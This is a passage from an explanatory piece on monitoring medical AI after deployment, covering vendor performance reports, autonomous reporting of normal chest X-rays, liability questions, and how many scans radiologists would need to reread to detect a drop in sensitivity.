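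Manufacturers' reports can leave out changes in accuracy, as an earlier example shows. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* describes four American health systems that used LumineticsCore, a newer name for the IDx-DR eye-screening software. The manufacturer tracked how much each system used the software and sent them performance reports, with targets for the number of eye exams per month. A clinic could meet such a target while the software missed more disease than before. Only one of the four systems had its own eye specialists and a quality-improvement team.

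The case for making vendors responsible for monitoring is strongest for small clinics. Stanford HAI advises policymakers to consider requiring vendors to monitor their tools after deployment. Such a rule would help clinics without data scientists, but the clinics would still have to supply outcomes, since a vendor can't calculate sensitivity from its software's output alone. Hospitals can also use the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI programme to monitor how algorithms perform in real use without relying on the vendor.

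### When no radiologist reads the scan

In the brain-bleed example, radiologists read every scan, which provided a second safeguard. Some manufacturers want their tools to issue reports without a radiologist. Oxipit has European certification for software that autonomously reports chest X-rays showing no abnormality. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* explains that UK radiation law still forbids this use, because a human operator has to sign off each report. A hospital may not always be allowed to use a tool for the purpose it is sold for.

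The instructions for radiology AI typically make the healthcare professional who uses the tool responsible for every decision, which is hard to apply when nobody looks at the image. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible for an autonomous tool's errors and others the hospital, and the UK has no established framework for deciding. The doctor who requested the X-ray could also be held responsible, although she may have had no reason to doubt a report marked "normal". But she knows things about the patient that the software may not. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if his X-ray really is normal.

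Removing the radiologist also removes the easiest source of correct answers to check the tool against. Suppose a department takes 1,000 chest X-rays a week and half are abnormal. Studies of autonomous reporting have found sensitivities above 99% with specificities between 28% and 67%. At 99% sensitivity and 50% specificity, the tool would call 255 X-rays normal each week, five of them wrongly. If its sensitivity fell to 97%, it would call 265 normal, 15 of them wrongly. The number called normal would hardly change, so a chart of the tool's outputs would be unlikely to reveal the fall.

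Radiologists could detect the fall by rereading a random sample of the X-rays that the tool labelled normal. They would need to reread about 160 for an 80% chance of detecting it, with no more than a 5% chance of a false warning. At 20 a week, that would take eight weeks, during which the tool would wrongly clear 80 more abnormal X-rays than before. Rereading 80 a week would cut the delay to two weeks and the extra errors to 20, but radiologists would then be reading almost a third of the X-rays that the tool was supposed to save them from reading.

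A confirmed fault would also take more work to correct. In the brain-bleed example, the hospital had to look into 24 delayed cases. If the tool had issued final reports for the scans it did not flag, radiologists would have had to read all 373 of them, and some of those patients would already have gone home.
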